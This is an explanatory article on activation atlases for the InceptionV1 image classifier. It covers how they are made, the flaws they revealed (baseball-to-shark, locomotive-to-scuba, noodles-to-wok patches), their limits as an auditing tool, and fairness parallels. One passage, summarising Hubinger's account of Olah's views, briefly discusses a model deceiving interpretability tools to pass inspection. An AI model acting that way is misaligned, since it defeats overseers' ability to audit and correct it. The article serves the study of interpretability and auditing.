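# Activation atlases and the claim that looking inside a neural network exposes exploitable flaws

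## What was the activation atlas supposed to show about safety?

An activation atlas is a map of what a neural network has learned to recognise in images. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson of Google, with Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah of the AI laboratory OpenAI, introduced the technique on 6 March 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in the online journal Distill. Carter announced it the same day on Google's research blog, and Olah and Schubert wrote another account for OpenAI. By reading the map, the researchers found mistaken associations inside a well-known image classifier. They then fooled the classifier by pasting small pictures into photographs. For example, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark". Olah and Schubert presented the technique as a way to help audit neural networks,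 which means examining a trained model for flaws before anyone releases it or relies on it.

The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Carter ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the Distill article. Schubert did the numerical analysis of the pasted pictures, and Johnson helped inspire the original idea and gave advice throughout. Olah had founded Distill to give this kind of research its own journal, and an outside researcher, Phillip Isola, served as acting editor for the article.

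### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The atlas researchers studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described this network after it won that year's ImageNet classification contest. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. The contest uses a shorter list of 1,000 classes, such as "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan", and "ImageNet" below means that 1,000-class set.

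A neural network learns to tell a snorkel from a frying pan without anyone writing rules for it. During training, a program shows the network a labelled photograph, compares the network's answer with the label, and adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the answer will be closer next time. InceptionV1 has just under seven million weights, going by the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. No person chose the weights' values, so the finished network is much harder to read than an ordinary program.

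The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A layer consists of neurons, small calculations that each produce one number, which is higher when the pattern the neuron detects is present. Carter gives the examples of a neuron that responds to a dog's ear and one in an earlier layer that responds to a high-contrast vertical line. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers with weights. The atlas researchers group these into larger blocks, such as mixed4c, which is about halfway through the network, and call each block a layer.

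The network's mixed4c layer applies the same 512 neurons at each position in a 14 by 14 grid over the image. Each of the 196 positions therefore has a list of 512 numbers, called an activation vector, that records how strongly each neuron fired there. A single photograph produces about 100,000 numbers at this layer, none with a unit or a name. To make an atlas, the researchers gather activation vectors from a million photographs, average similar ones, and turn the averages into pictures.

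The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "grey whale" is one point higher than the logit for "great white shark", the classifier assigns the whale about 2.7 times the shark's probability. Pasting another picture into the image can add evidence for the wrong class, in this case the shark. If that raises the shark's logit by two points and leaves the whale's unchanged, the shark becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the whale, even if every pixel of the whale is still there.

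### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can also reach the correct label for the wrong reason. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a network that detects grass will get most cows right. Grass is then a spurious correlation, because it accompanies cows in the training data but is not part of what makes an animal a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of decision rule a shortcut and describes classifiers that fail on a cow standing on a beach. It also recounts a more serious case, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and this helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more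 common at some hospitals than at others.

Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data and measure accuracy on it, but if cows stand on grass in the training photographs, they stand on grass in the test photographs too. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy network that tells stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all pass the ordinary test. To tell these rules apart, someone has to build test pictures that break the correlation, which usually requires suspecting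 it first.

An adversarial example is, at least on its face, a different kind of failure. It is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. In the best-known form, an algorithm changes the pixels too slightly for a person to see, but enough to make the classifier wrong. An optimized adversarial patch is a small, visible picture, often meaningless to a person, whose pixels an algorithm has computed to force a chosen classification. The baseball, by contrast, is a hand-made patch, a natural picture that a person chooses based on an understanding of the model and pastes into an image.

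The hand-made patch is more useful as a test of the atlas than as a weapon. Olah acknowledged in WIRED's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) that saboteurs have easier and subtler methods. Someone who concludes from the atlas that a baseball-like detector supports "great white shark" has made a prediction about the network, and can test it by pasting a baseball into an image.

### Three accounts of one result

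The researchers' three texts draw different lessons from this. In the Distill article, Carter and colleagues wrote that atlases can reveal "high-level misunderstandings in a model that can be exploited". "High-level" here means that the model confuses things a person can name, rather than being fooled by invisible pixel changes. They hoped that knowing about such misunderstandings would build confidence in models and show where a model does not do what its makers want. But they gave at least as much room to other uses, such as painting with a network's features as a palette or searching large collections of images. They had tried the patches on only one model, and they judged atlases in their present form inadequate for helping researchers improve a model, partly because atlases of two slightly different models cannot usefully be compared.

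Writing for Google's readers, Carter used the baseball example again but described it less alarmingly, as the hint of a shortcut in "this research model". He hoped that atlases would help to make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable". His first paragraph mentions self-driving cars as an example of where neural networks are used, and he then raises the problem that how these networks work remains something of a mystery.

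Olah and Schubert, writing for OpenAI, gave safety as the reason for the work. They argued that not knowing what goes on inside neural networks makes it harder to audit them and, where the stakes are high, to ensure that they are safe. They compared neural networks with critical software, which engineers can check before deployment by reviewing every path through the code or by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Neural networks allow far less of this. They said that people can use an atlas to discover problems they had not anticipated, and they named two kinds: a network that relies on a spurious correlation, and a network that uses one feature for two classes and misbehaves as a result. They were particularly interested in an example of the first kind, in which noodles count as evidence for a wok, because it resembles the way a model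 might come to treat people unfairly, by picking up something that accompanies the right answer without causing it.

The software comparison implies more assurance than anyone claimed for the atlas. An engineer who has reviewed every path through a program, or proved it correct, can draw a conclusion about the whole program, but finding an odd detector on a map only supports a conclusion about that detector. Olah and Schubert claimed only that people *can* discover flaws this way, which could be true even if they missed most of them, but the word "audit" encourages readers to expect assurance about the whole network.

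Olah told reporters that week why he thought the method was still worth having. In The Verge's *A new tool from Google and OpenAI lets us better see through …*, he said that researchers can throw test data at a system to try to trick it, but that their knowledge of what can go wrong will always limit this approach. The atlas offered a tool for "surfacing unknown-unknown problems". The stars and moons example presents the same difficulty, because a tester has to suspect that location matters before moving the shapes. A map of the network's features might give the tester a reason to suspect it. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, Olah said that to the extent people worry about these systems in the real world, being able to look through them and audit them may be really important.

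Jeff Clune, then a professor at the University of Wyoming, was not involved in the study. He told WIRED that the atlas was a useful step but somewhat limited in its usefulness for now, because networks had grown far faster than anyone's ability to make them interpretable.

### Inspect, discard, try again

The short OpenAI post doesn't say what an auditor should do after finding a flaw. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a fuller argument on 1 November 2019, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability across most kinds of task. Hubinger had talked at length with Olah, but he warned that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah commented on the AI Alignment Forum copy that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and added that many of the ideas came from colleagues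 and from the circle around Distill.

Auditing comes first among the four benefits of interpretability that Hubinger lists, in what he gives as Olah's order of importance. Training may produce a model that has learned something other than what its makers wanted, perhaps a proxy that worked well enough on the training data but could be dangerous elsewhere. Before deployment, the makers would use every interpretability tool they have to see what the model learned. If it learned the wrong thing, they would discard it and train another, which Hubinger calls a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. Ideally, they would audit continually as they build more capable systems, so that they catch problems early.

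Hubinger writes that the mulligan helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. A model that behaved well in order to pass inspection would defeat the purpose. InceptionV1 meets this condition because it was trained to label photographs, and its training did not involve inspecting its internals. Success with InceptionV1 would therefore not show whether the tools work on a deceptive model.

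A second attempt at training may also fail to remove the flaw. A network retrained on the same photographs of cows in meadows will probably learn about grass again, so its makers must understand the flaw well enough to change the data or the method. If they keep retraining until the tools reveal no flaws, they may end up with a model whose flaws the tools don't reveal. Another of the four benefits is that interpretability tools can give the model feedback during training, and Hubinger similarly worries that this might make the model look transparent without being so.

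Olah was more hopeful than Clune about larger models. According to Hubinger, Olah had found that more powerful networks tend to have crisper and more recognisable concepts, as InceptionV1 did compared with its predecessor AlexNet, and expected this to continue up to about human level. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post on the forum, found that evidence weak. He pointed out that a system may well use concepts people would understand without people being able to recover them from its parts, a problem neuroscientists have with human brains.

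### Five conditions

Hubinger also reports that Olah's team at OpenAI wanted auditing tools that reliably catch problems without having to "get lucky", and that it was measuring its progress with a game in which one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another tries to find it. A striking discovery made with the atlas would therefore not have met the team's own standard. But none of the 2019 texts specifies what would be enough for a real model with real flaws. A case supports the claim that looking inside a model catches its flaws before release only if at least the following five things are true of it.

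1. **The map shows something true of the model.** An atlas consists of pictures that an algorithm generates from averaged numbers, and people readily find familiar shapes in ambiguous pictures. Olah himself told WIRED of the worry in interpretability work that "maybe you're fooling yourself".

2. **A person can read from the map a flaw not known before.** Explaining a failure that has already come to light is much easier, because the reader knows what to look for.

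3. **Examining the data and the outputs would not have found the flaw as cheaply.** A spurious correlation is in the photographs before it is in the network. An auditor might find it by counting what the photographs contain, or by trying altered images on the model, and never look inside.

4. **The search finds most flaws of its kind, not one by luck.** A single discovery proves that one flaw existed. A clean report is reassuring only if the search would probably have turned up a flaw had there been one.

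5. **The finding comes before release and leads to a repair or to discarding the model.** A flaw that researchers discover in a model already in use may teach them a great deal, but by then people have been relying on the model.

A case that meets only the first two can still be a real scientific result, because it shows that a person can learn about a network's faults by studying its internals. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs the rest.

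## How is an activation atlas made?

Earlier methods for looking inside an image classifier gave either detail or breadth. Researchers could generate a picture of what activates one neuron, but a network usually uses its neurons in combination. They could also visualize the activation vector at each position in one photograph, but this showed only how the network handles that photograph. Andrej Karpathy achieved breadth in 2014 by laying out a whole dataset on a page, placing photographs together when a network responded to them similarly. The page showed only the photographs, so viewers had to guess what the network responded to in them.

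*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* keeps the layout but replaces the photographs with feature visualizations, which are images that an algorithm generates to match activation vectors. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which can spell any English word but teach a learner less about English than common words do. The atlas is meant to show the equivalent of common words, the combinations of neurons that real photographs activate.

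### From a million photographs to a grid

The researchers ran a million photographs, picked at random from the ImageNet training set, through InceptionV1. From each photograph they kept the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges, where the border of the image affects the responses. At the layer mixed4c, this keeps one of the 196 vectors that each photograph produces.

Each layer needs its own atlas, and the length of the vectors varies by layer. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019), which presents another way of mapping the same network, gives lengths of 256 for the early layer mixed3a and 480 for mixed3b. Szegedy and colleagues list 1,024 for mixed5b, the last layer before the logits.

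The vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a program has to give each one a place on a flat page before people can view them. The researchers used two standard programs, UMAP for atlases of a whole layer and t-SNE for atlases of a single class. Both are designed to keep neighbours together. t-SNE, for instance, first measures how close each pair of vectors is in the original space, using weights that count near neighbours heavily and distant pairs hardly at all. It then moves the points on the page in small steps until their closeness there matches those weights as well as it can. This method penalises misplacing two near neighbours much more than getting the distance between two far-apart groups wrong.

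Distances on a map made this way are therefore much less reliable than those on a road map. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP may not match those in the original space.

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that some studies found meaningful clusters in t-SNE's output, while others found that it can exaggerate them. Closeness is not entirely reliable either, because *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) cites practical evidence that both programs are worse at showing true neighbourhoods than at separating clusters. Adjacent pictures in an atlas still probably stand for similar vectors. *Cluster and then Embed* implies that the width of a gap between two regions, or the area a region covers, is much weaker evidence about the vectors.

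Next, the program lays a grid over the page and averages all the vectors that fall in each cell. The interactive atlas on Distill offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. With a million vectors, each cell holds an average of 2,500 in the coarsest grid and about ten in the finest. The program then generates one picture, or icon, for each average, and can make the icon larger where the cell holds more vectors.

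At mixed4c, the map has animal heads at the top left. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gives way to beaches and water. Text and people are on the other side, and round fruit lies between the people and the animals, sorted mostly by colour. Carter and colleagues trace paths across the map, such as one from water over a beach to rocky cliffs. They drew these paths on the flat map and caution that they do not know what the routes look like in the original space.

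### Turning an average into a picture

To make an icon, the program works backwards from an averaged vector to an image. It starts by feeding an image of random noise to the network. It compares the resulting activation vector with the averaged one and adjusts each pixel to improve the match, then repeats the comparison and adjustment hundreds of times. Throughout, it slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the image so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

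The program needs a score for the match. Call the target vector $v$ and the vector that the current image produces $h$. The usual score is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues used this instead:

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^{n}\theta$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The right-hand side is the ordinary dot product multiplied by $\cos^n\theta$. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

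The angle matters because the direction of an activation vector records which neurons fire and in what proportion, while its length records how strongly they fire. Rathore and colleagues explain that an image can get a high dot product even though much of its vector points away from the target. In an invented example with two neurons and the target $(1, 0)$, one image produces $(10, 10)$ and another produces $(6, 0)$. Their dot products are 10 and 6, so the first image scores higher, although half of what it excites is unrelated to the target. Multiplying each dot product by the cosine raised to the power $n = 4$ changes the scores to 2.5 and 6, so the second image scores higher. If the score were the cosine alone, $(0.01, 0)$ would score as high as $(6, 0)$, and the program could settle on an image that barely excites the network.

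*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook the researchers released, sets $n$ to 4. It also applies a correction called whitening. Activation vectors vary far more in some directions than in others, and whitening rescales the space to even this out. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures, but wrote that they did not yet fully understand why.

This process limits how informative the icons can be. Rathore and colleagues, who generated pictures with the same objective, warn that some remain abstract and hard to interpret. But some independent evidence suggests that an atlas can show real structure. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) made atlases of two small networks that read handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its next-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both networks were 99.0% accurate, but only the wide network's atlas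 had separate groups for fours with a closed top and sevens with a crossbar.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari took this as a hint that wide networks hold information they do not need for their original task, and they tested the idea without using atlases. They trained networks of different widths on one task, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a new task. The wide networks did much better on the new task, though width had made almost no difference on the old one. Gilboa and Gur-Ari acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the narrow networks having too few neurons to pass the information on. Still, an idea drawn from the atlas held up in a separate experiment, which is the kind of support the first of the five conditions calls for.

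### Which class a cell supports

An icon gives an idea of what a group of neurons detects. To find a mistaken association, the reader also needs to know what the network does with it, and for this the researchers used attribution. For an activation vector $h$ and a class $c$, they computed

$$a_c = h \cdot \nabla_{h}\,\text{logit}_c$$

The gradient, $\nabla_{h}\,\text{logit}_c$, gives the rate at which the logit of class $c$ rises with each neuron's activation. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the results. The vector supports the class if the total is positive and counts against it if the total is negative.

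A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose a layer has three neurons and a cell contains two activation vectors, $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(4, 0, 1)$, whose average is $(3, 0, 1)$. Let the gradient be $(0.5, -1, 0.2)$ for "shark" and $(0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$ for "whale".

| Activation vector | Attribution to "shark" | Attribution to "whale" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
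| (4, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Average: (3, 0, 1) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The second neuron would greatly lower the shark's logit if it fired, but it contributes nothing here because it is inactive. The cell adds 1.2 more to the shark's logit than to the whale's, so it belongs on the shark side when the two classes are compared. Under softmax, that difference multiplies the shark's probability relative to the whale's by about 3.3.

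At mixed5b this calculation is exact. Going by the layer list in Szegedy and colleagues, mixed5b has a 7 by 7 grid of positions. The network averages the 49 activation vectors and passes the result through a single linear layer, which gives

$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} w_c \cdot h_p$$

where $h_p$ is the activation vector at position $p$, $w_c$ is a fixed list of weights for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient at every position is $w_c/49$, whatever the photograph. The 49 attributions and the constant add up to the logit, with nothing left over.

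The gradient at earlier layers depends on the rest of the photograph. The network's neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a later neuron just below its threshold has no effect on the gradient, even if slightly more input would activate it. Carter and colleagues therefore treated all the later layers as linear. This gives a good estimate for tiny changes in activation, but pasting a baseball into a photograph is a large change. Researchers can use an attribution at a middle layer to choose a patch, but they have to run the altered photograph through the network to find out whether it works.

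The label on each cell involves a further approximation. For the label, the researchers computed an attribution for every vector in its own photograph and averaged the results, but they generated the icon from the averaged vector. The two methods agree in the table because both vectors have the same gradients. If the shark gradient for the second vector were $(0.1, -1, 0.2)$, the average attribution would be 0.9, while multiplying the averaged vector by the averaged gradient would give 1.1. At layers before mixed5b, a cell's icon and label therefore describe slightly different things.

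The labels are least useful in early layers, where a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence of the class. Average attributions there are tiny, and the top classes are fairly arbitrary. Even at mixed4c, some areas of plain water are labelled "starfish" or "sea lion", with no animal in the icon. Carter and colleagues found it reassuring that the network uses the same water detectors for sea animals as for "seashore". But water is only context for a starfish, as grass is for a cow, and a starfish can appear without it. The atlas can show that the network associates water with starfish, but a person has to decide whether that is a sensible use of context or a spurious correlation.

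### Atlases of one class and of two

An atlas of a whole layer is too crowded for studying one class. The researchers first tried fading out every icon that contributes little to a chosen class. For "fireboat" at layer mixed4d, this left clusters of windows, crane-like shapes and water, which later layers apparently combine into a fireboat. The window cluster supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The two classes differed mainly in background, with water for "fireboat" and buildings for "streetcar".

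They then removed the other vectors and ran the layout program again on those that remained, which gives a class activation atlas. t-SNE usually worked better than UMAP here. They suspected this was because the data was much sparser. The class atlas for "red fox" in Carter's post for Google shows pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, along with snowy or wooded backgrounds. The one for "ibex" shows horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides.

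Carter and colleagues describe two filters for deciding which vectors belong to a class. The strongest-attribution filter keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than it supports any other. For "snorkel", this filter keeps ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. It drops fish, which count towards "snorkel" because they often appear with snorkellers, but support other classes more strongly. The magnitude filter keeps every vector with a large attribution to the chosen class, even if it supports another class more.

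The choice of filter can determine whether a flaw is visible. Suppose a vector adds 1.7 points to "great white shark" and 3 points to "baseball". The strongest-attribution filter would drop it from the shark's atlas, but the magnitude filter would keep it. The baseball-like detector is a real example because the class it supports most is "baseball", so an auditor who used only the strongest-attribution filter would probably have missed it.

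The researchers found the mistaken associations with another view, which compares two classes. They took vectors that matter to either class and plotted each one horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes. Vectors that strongly favour "wok" go far to one side, those that favour "frying pan" go to the other, and those that support both equally go in the middle. t-SNE sets the vertical positions, placing similar vectors near each other. Most of what appears is unsurprising. For example, Olah and Schubert write in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* that the frying pans are squarer and the woks rounder and deeper. The reader looks along the two sides for anything that doesn't belong.

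This view also depends less on the layout program than a full atlas does, because t-SNE determines only the vertical position. The attributions determine the horizontal position, so any errors in them affect it. But the reader has to choose which two classes to compare, and 1,000 classes make 499,500 possible pairs.

### How the method could hide a flaw

Carter and colleagues list the technique's limits themselves. Most of these limits matter for auditing because they can hide flaws.

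An atlas can show only what the sampled photographs activate in the network. The researchers used a million vectors and found that 100,000 were often enough to cover the main regions of the map. If a feature appears in one photograph in 10,000 and fills a tenth of the positions in it, a million vectors would include about ten examples of the feature, and 100,000 would include about one. The released notebook uses 100,000 vectors and draws no icon for a cell with ten or fewer vectors. It also moves points that lie far outside the main layout to the layout's border, where they mix with the other points there.

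Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, saw the restriction to sampled photographs as a strength. Most possible inputs look nothing like photographs, and he argued that people could not understand a description of what the network does with them. His argument gives good reason to expect readable icons, but the atlas can still miss a feature that is rare in the sample and common where people use the model.

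Averaging can hide a feature even when the sample contains it. For example, a cell might hold 100 vectors, of which 95 are $(3, 0, 1)$ and five are $(0, 4, 0)$. With the invented gradients from the table, each of the five counts 4 points against "shark" and 1.2 points in favour of "whale". The average is $(2.85, 0.2, 0.95)$, which still gives about 1.4 for "shark" and 0.5 for "whale". The icon and the label would both reflect the majority, and the reader would see no sign of the other five. A finer grid might separate them, but the finest one on Distill has 102,400 cells, far more than anyone is likely to examine one by one.

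The damage is worse if the layout program has already put unrelated vectors side by side. Rathore and colleagues raised this objection and built their own map to avoid the problem. Working in the original space, before any flattening, they sorted 300,000 activation vectors by length into 70 overlapping bands, grouped close vectors within each band, and linked groups that shared vectors. At mixed4c they found a chain of groups that split into two branches, one for animal legs and one for human faces. When they marked the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE layouts, the points were scattered all over the layouts.

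Rathore and colleagues then checked that the split between legs and faces was not an accident of their own method. They took about 86,000 vectors from the same neighbourhood and applied principal component analysis, a simpler projection that keeps the directions in which the data varies most. The vectors from the two branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. So a real grouping can be invisible in the kind of layout an atlas uses. However, the split is not itself a flaw, and their method also required them to choose settings, such as the number of bands.

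Carter and colleagues also tried grouping vectors in the original space, using three standard clustering methods. They went back to the flat grid because the clusters gave pictures that were "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and because a grid lets the viewer zoom. These are sensible reasons when designing a map to explore, but they are less reassuring for an audit, since a picture that is easier to read does not necessarily represent the network more accurately.

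Carter and colleagues also warn that the map can be very sensitive to the layout program's settings, and that UMAP and t-SNE may give different maps of the same vectors. Two auditors of the same network could therefore see different things next to each other, or one could see a feature that has been averaged away in the other's map. Making several maps would help. Each takes between several minutes and several hours to compute, so most of the time would go into reading them.

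Atlases of different layers do not line up. A window detector may be at the top of one map and at the bottom of the next, with nothing connecting the two. The reader can see that mixed4c has separate icons for sand and water and that mixed5b has icons that combine them, but cannot see how the separate icons lead to the combined ones. If a later layer combines two harmless detectors in the wrong way, the resulting flaw would be hard to trace back, and the earlier layer's atlas might show nothing odd.

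The atlas's most basic limit is that it shows only combinations of neuron activity that occurred in the sample, because a few hundred neurons can fire together in far more ways than anyone could list. Carter and colleagues write that it therefore does little to help people think about new combinations. One example is a grey whale with a baseball beside it. A map can have one icon that resembles a baseball and others that resemble the sea, but a person has to think of putting them together.

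*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) tries to recover part of what the atlas leaves out by building an atlas around a single feature. It selects images that matter to that feature and maps attribution vectors, which record how the neurons in a layer affect the feature, instead of activation vectors. It then feeds each finished icon back into the network and colours the icon's border according to how strongly the feature responds. The border shows whether the icon excites or inhibits the feature, which may not be clear from the picture alone.

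## Which flaws did the researchers find by reading the map?

Carter and colleagues published three mistaken associations in InceptionV1, each from a comparison of two classes that a person might also confuse.

### A steam locomotive under water

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* first compares "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The snorkel side has icons that resemble birds and clear tubes, while the scuba side has icons of shark-like creatures and of something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic icon was odd because its attribution strongly favoured "steam locomotive". Metal alone would not look wrong, since divers carry metal equipment.

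This puzzled the researchers, according to The Verge. "So we tested it," Carter said. They pasted a steam locomotive into an ImageNet photograph labelled "snorkel", and the classifier changed its answer to "scuba diver". They eventually worked out that the smooth, curved metal of a locomotive looks like a diver's air tanks. The network had apparently learned to use its locomotive detectors to find air tanks, which help to tell scuba divers from snorkellers.

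As the locomotive grew, the classifier's answer eventually changed to "steam locomotive". VentureBeat reported that "scuba diver" stayed among the top five answers even when the locomotive was nearly half the size of the photograph. VentureBeat describes the original photograph as one of a scuba diver, but the Distill article gives its label as "snorkel". "Scuba diver" would be a mistake only if the correct label is "snorkel".

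### A baseball for a shark's mouth

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looked odd. WIRED's reporter thought that someone squinting at it might see rows of white teeth and gums, or perhaps the seams of a baseball. The same detector appeared in the class atlas for "great white shark" at layer mixed5b, where attribution linked it to many kinds of balls, with "baseball" ranked first. Carter and colleagues inferred that it detected both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark.

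The researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph labelled "grey whale". A small baseball changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

An invented example shows why the answer passes through "great white shark" on the way. Suppose the logits start at 10 for the whale, 8 for the shark and 2 for the baseball. Each position that the pasted baseball covers adds 0.5 points to the whale, 1.7 to the shark and 3 to the baseball. (The example ignores whatever evidence the patch hides.)

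| Positions covered | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Grey whale |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 5 | Grey whale |
| 2 | 11 | 11.4 | 8 | Great white shark |
| 4 | 12 | 14.8 | 14 | Great white shark |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 17 | Baseball |

In general, the shark overtakes the whale once the number of covered positions $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{z_{\text{whale}} - z_{\text{shark}}}{a_{\text{shark}} - a_{\text{whale}}}$$

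where $z$ is a starting logit and $a$ is the amount that each covered position adds. Here the threshold is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The baseball overtakes the shark by the same rule at 6/1.3, or about 4.6. Between those sizes the patch has the intended effect. The shark's logit keeps rising even after the baseball overtakes it, which would also help to explain why "scuba diver" stayed in the top five as the locomotive grew.

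The formula also shows that a patch works most easily on a photograph that is already hard for the classifier to label, because the gap on the top line is then small. The whale photograph may well have been one of these. It showed a fin cutting through the water, and WIRED's reporter would not have tried to guess which animal the fin belonged to.

### Noodles for a wok

The comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" showed different foods on the two sides. One icon on the wok side clearly resembled noodles, and it had a strong attribution towards "carbonara", the pasta dish. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

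Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photograph labelled "frying pan". The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for "snorkel" and "grey whale". They explained that the noodle icons were nearer the middle of the comparison, which meant that noodles supported "wok" only somewhat more than "frying pan".

Changing the invented numbers can change the result. Suppose "frying pan" starts at 10, "wok" at 8 and "carbonara" at 2, and each position covered by noodles adds 1.4, 1.7 and 3 points respectively. "Wok" would need seven positions to overtake "frying pan", but "carbonara" overtakes both by the sixth. Noodles of any size would therefore fail to produce the answer "wok" unless it started closer to "frying pan". OpenAI found that the noodles fooled the classifier a little under half the time.

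### A wrong inference and a shared detector

The three patches caused errors by exploiting two kinds of flaw. The noodle detector seems to detect noodles correctly, but the network wrongly counts noodles as evidence for a wok, a spurious correlation it learned from the training data. In the other two cases, the network has one detector for two things that look alike. Carter and colleagues call such a detector a multi-use feature. Correlation doesn't explain these two errors, because locomotives don't appear with scuba divers in photographs, nor do baseballs appear with sharks.

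The two kinds of flaw are easy to confuse, partly because the word "shortcut", which Carter's post for Google uses for the baseball, covers both. Enlarging the patch doesn't distinguish them either, because the arithmetic is the same whether a noodle detector responds to noodles or a teeth detector responds to a baseball. To tell the flaws apart, someone has to check whether the pasted object appears alongside the class in the training photographs.

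The kind of flaw affects who is likely to run into it. People cook noodles in frying pans, so the wok error could occur in an ordinary kitchen without anyone trying to cause it. Very few photographs show a baseball beside a whale, so a multi-use feature like that one could stay harmless for years unless someone set out to exploit it. A multi-use feature that confused two things people often photograph together would cause trouble much sooner.

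The diagnosis is less certain for the noodles than for the other two. Carter and colleagues only suspected an imbalance in the training photographs, and they did not report a count of the photographs. The detector might also respond to other stringy food cooked in woks, such as bean sprouts or shredded cabbage. In that case it would also be partly a multi-use feature.

### Why OpenAI singled out the noodles

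Patches based on multi-use features were often more effective, but Olah and Schubert valued the noodles because they structurally resemble problems of fairness and bias. Noodles are "correlated, but not causal, with the correct answer".

A model might learn to screen job applications from a company's past hiring decisions. If many of the people hired had rowed at university, the model may count rowing in an applicant's favour, much as the image classifier counts noodles as evidence of a wok. Rowing makes nobody better at the job, so the model would match past decisions well but put applicants who never had the chance to row at an unfair disadvantage. An auditor who could see that a rowing detector supports "hire" would have a reason to object before the model rejected anyone.

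The parallel is sound but incomplete, because bias can also take the form of a shared detector. In 2021 OpenAI examined the neurons of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Fortune (2021) reported that the researchers found a "Middle East" neuron that also responded to images and words associated with terrorism. This resembles the noodles example, because the model has picked up an association from its data. They also found a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which is closer to the baseball example. OpenAI noted the likeness to racist photo tagging that had already caused problems at Google. This neuron does not prove that CLIP would mislabel anyone, but it shows that an auditor concerned about bias would need to look for shared detectors as well as spurious correlations.

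Carter and colleagues noticed that the atlas's icons of people at mixed4c had a uniform skin colour, and they suspected that this reflected the training photographs. The observation bears directly on fairness, because the classifier might have done worse on photographs of people with other skin colours. The researchers did not investigate further, and the icons alone could not show whether it did.

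The person who finds an association of this kind doesn't always see it as a flaw. Carter told The Verge that in the snorkel comparison, deep-water animals such as turtles were near "scuba diver" and surface animals such as birds were near "snorkel". A turtle doesn't make someone a scuba diver, just as noodles don't make a pan a wok, but Carter called this "sort of like a deeper understanding of the world" and found it exciting.

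### Did the map come before the suspicion?

By the researchers' and reporters' accounts, the atlas revealed these flaws before the researchers suspected them, which matters a great deal for auditing. Carter and colleagues write that the class atlas revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". Carter told VentureBeat that they did not know about the link between noodles and woks until the atlas revealed it. The Verge reports that the researchers saw the locomotive's attribution, were puzzled, ran the test and only later found an explanation. According to WIRED, they were browsing the icons for whales and sharks when they noticed that one looked like a baseball.

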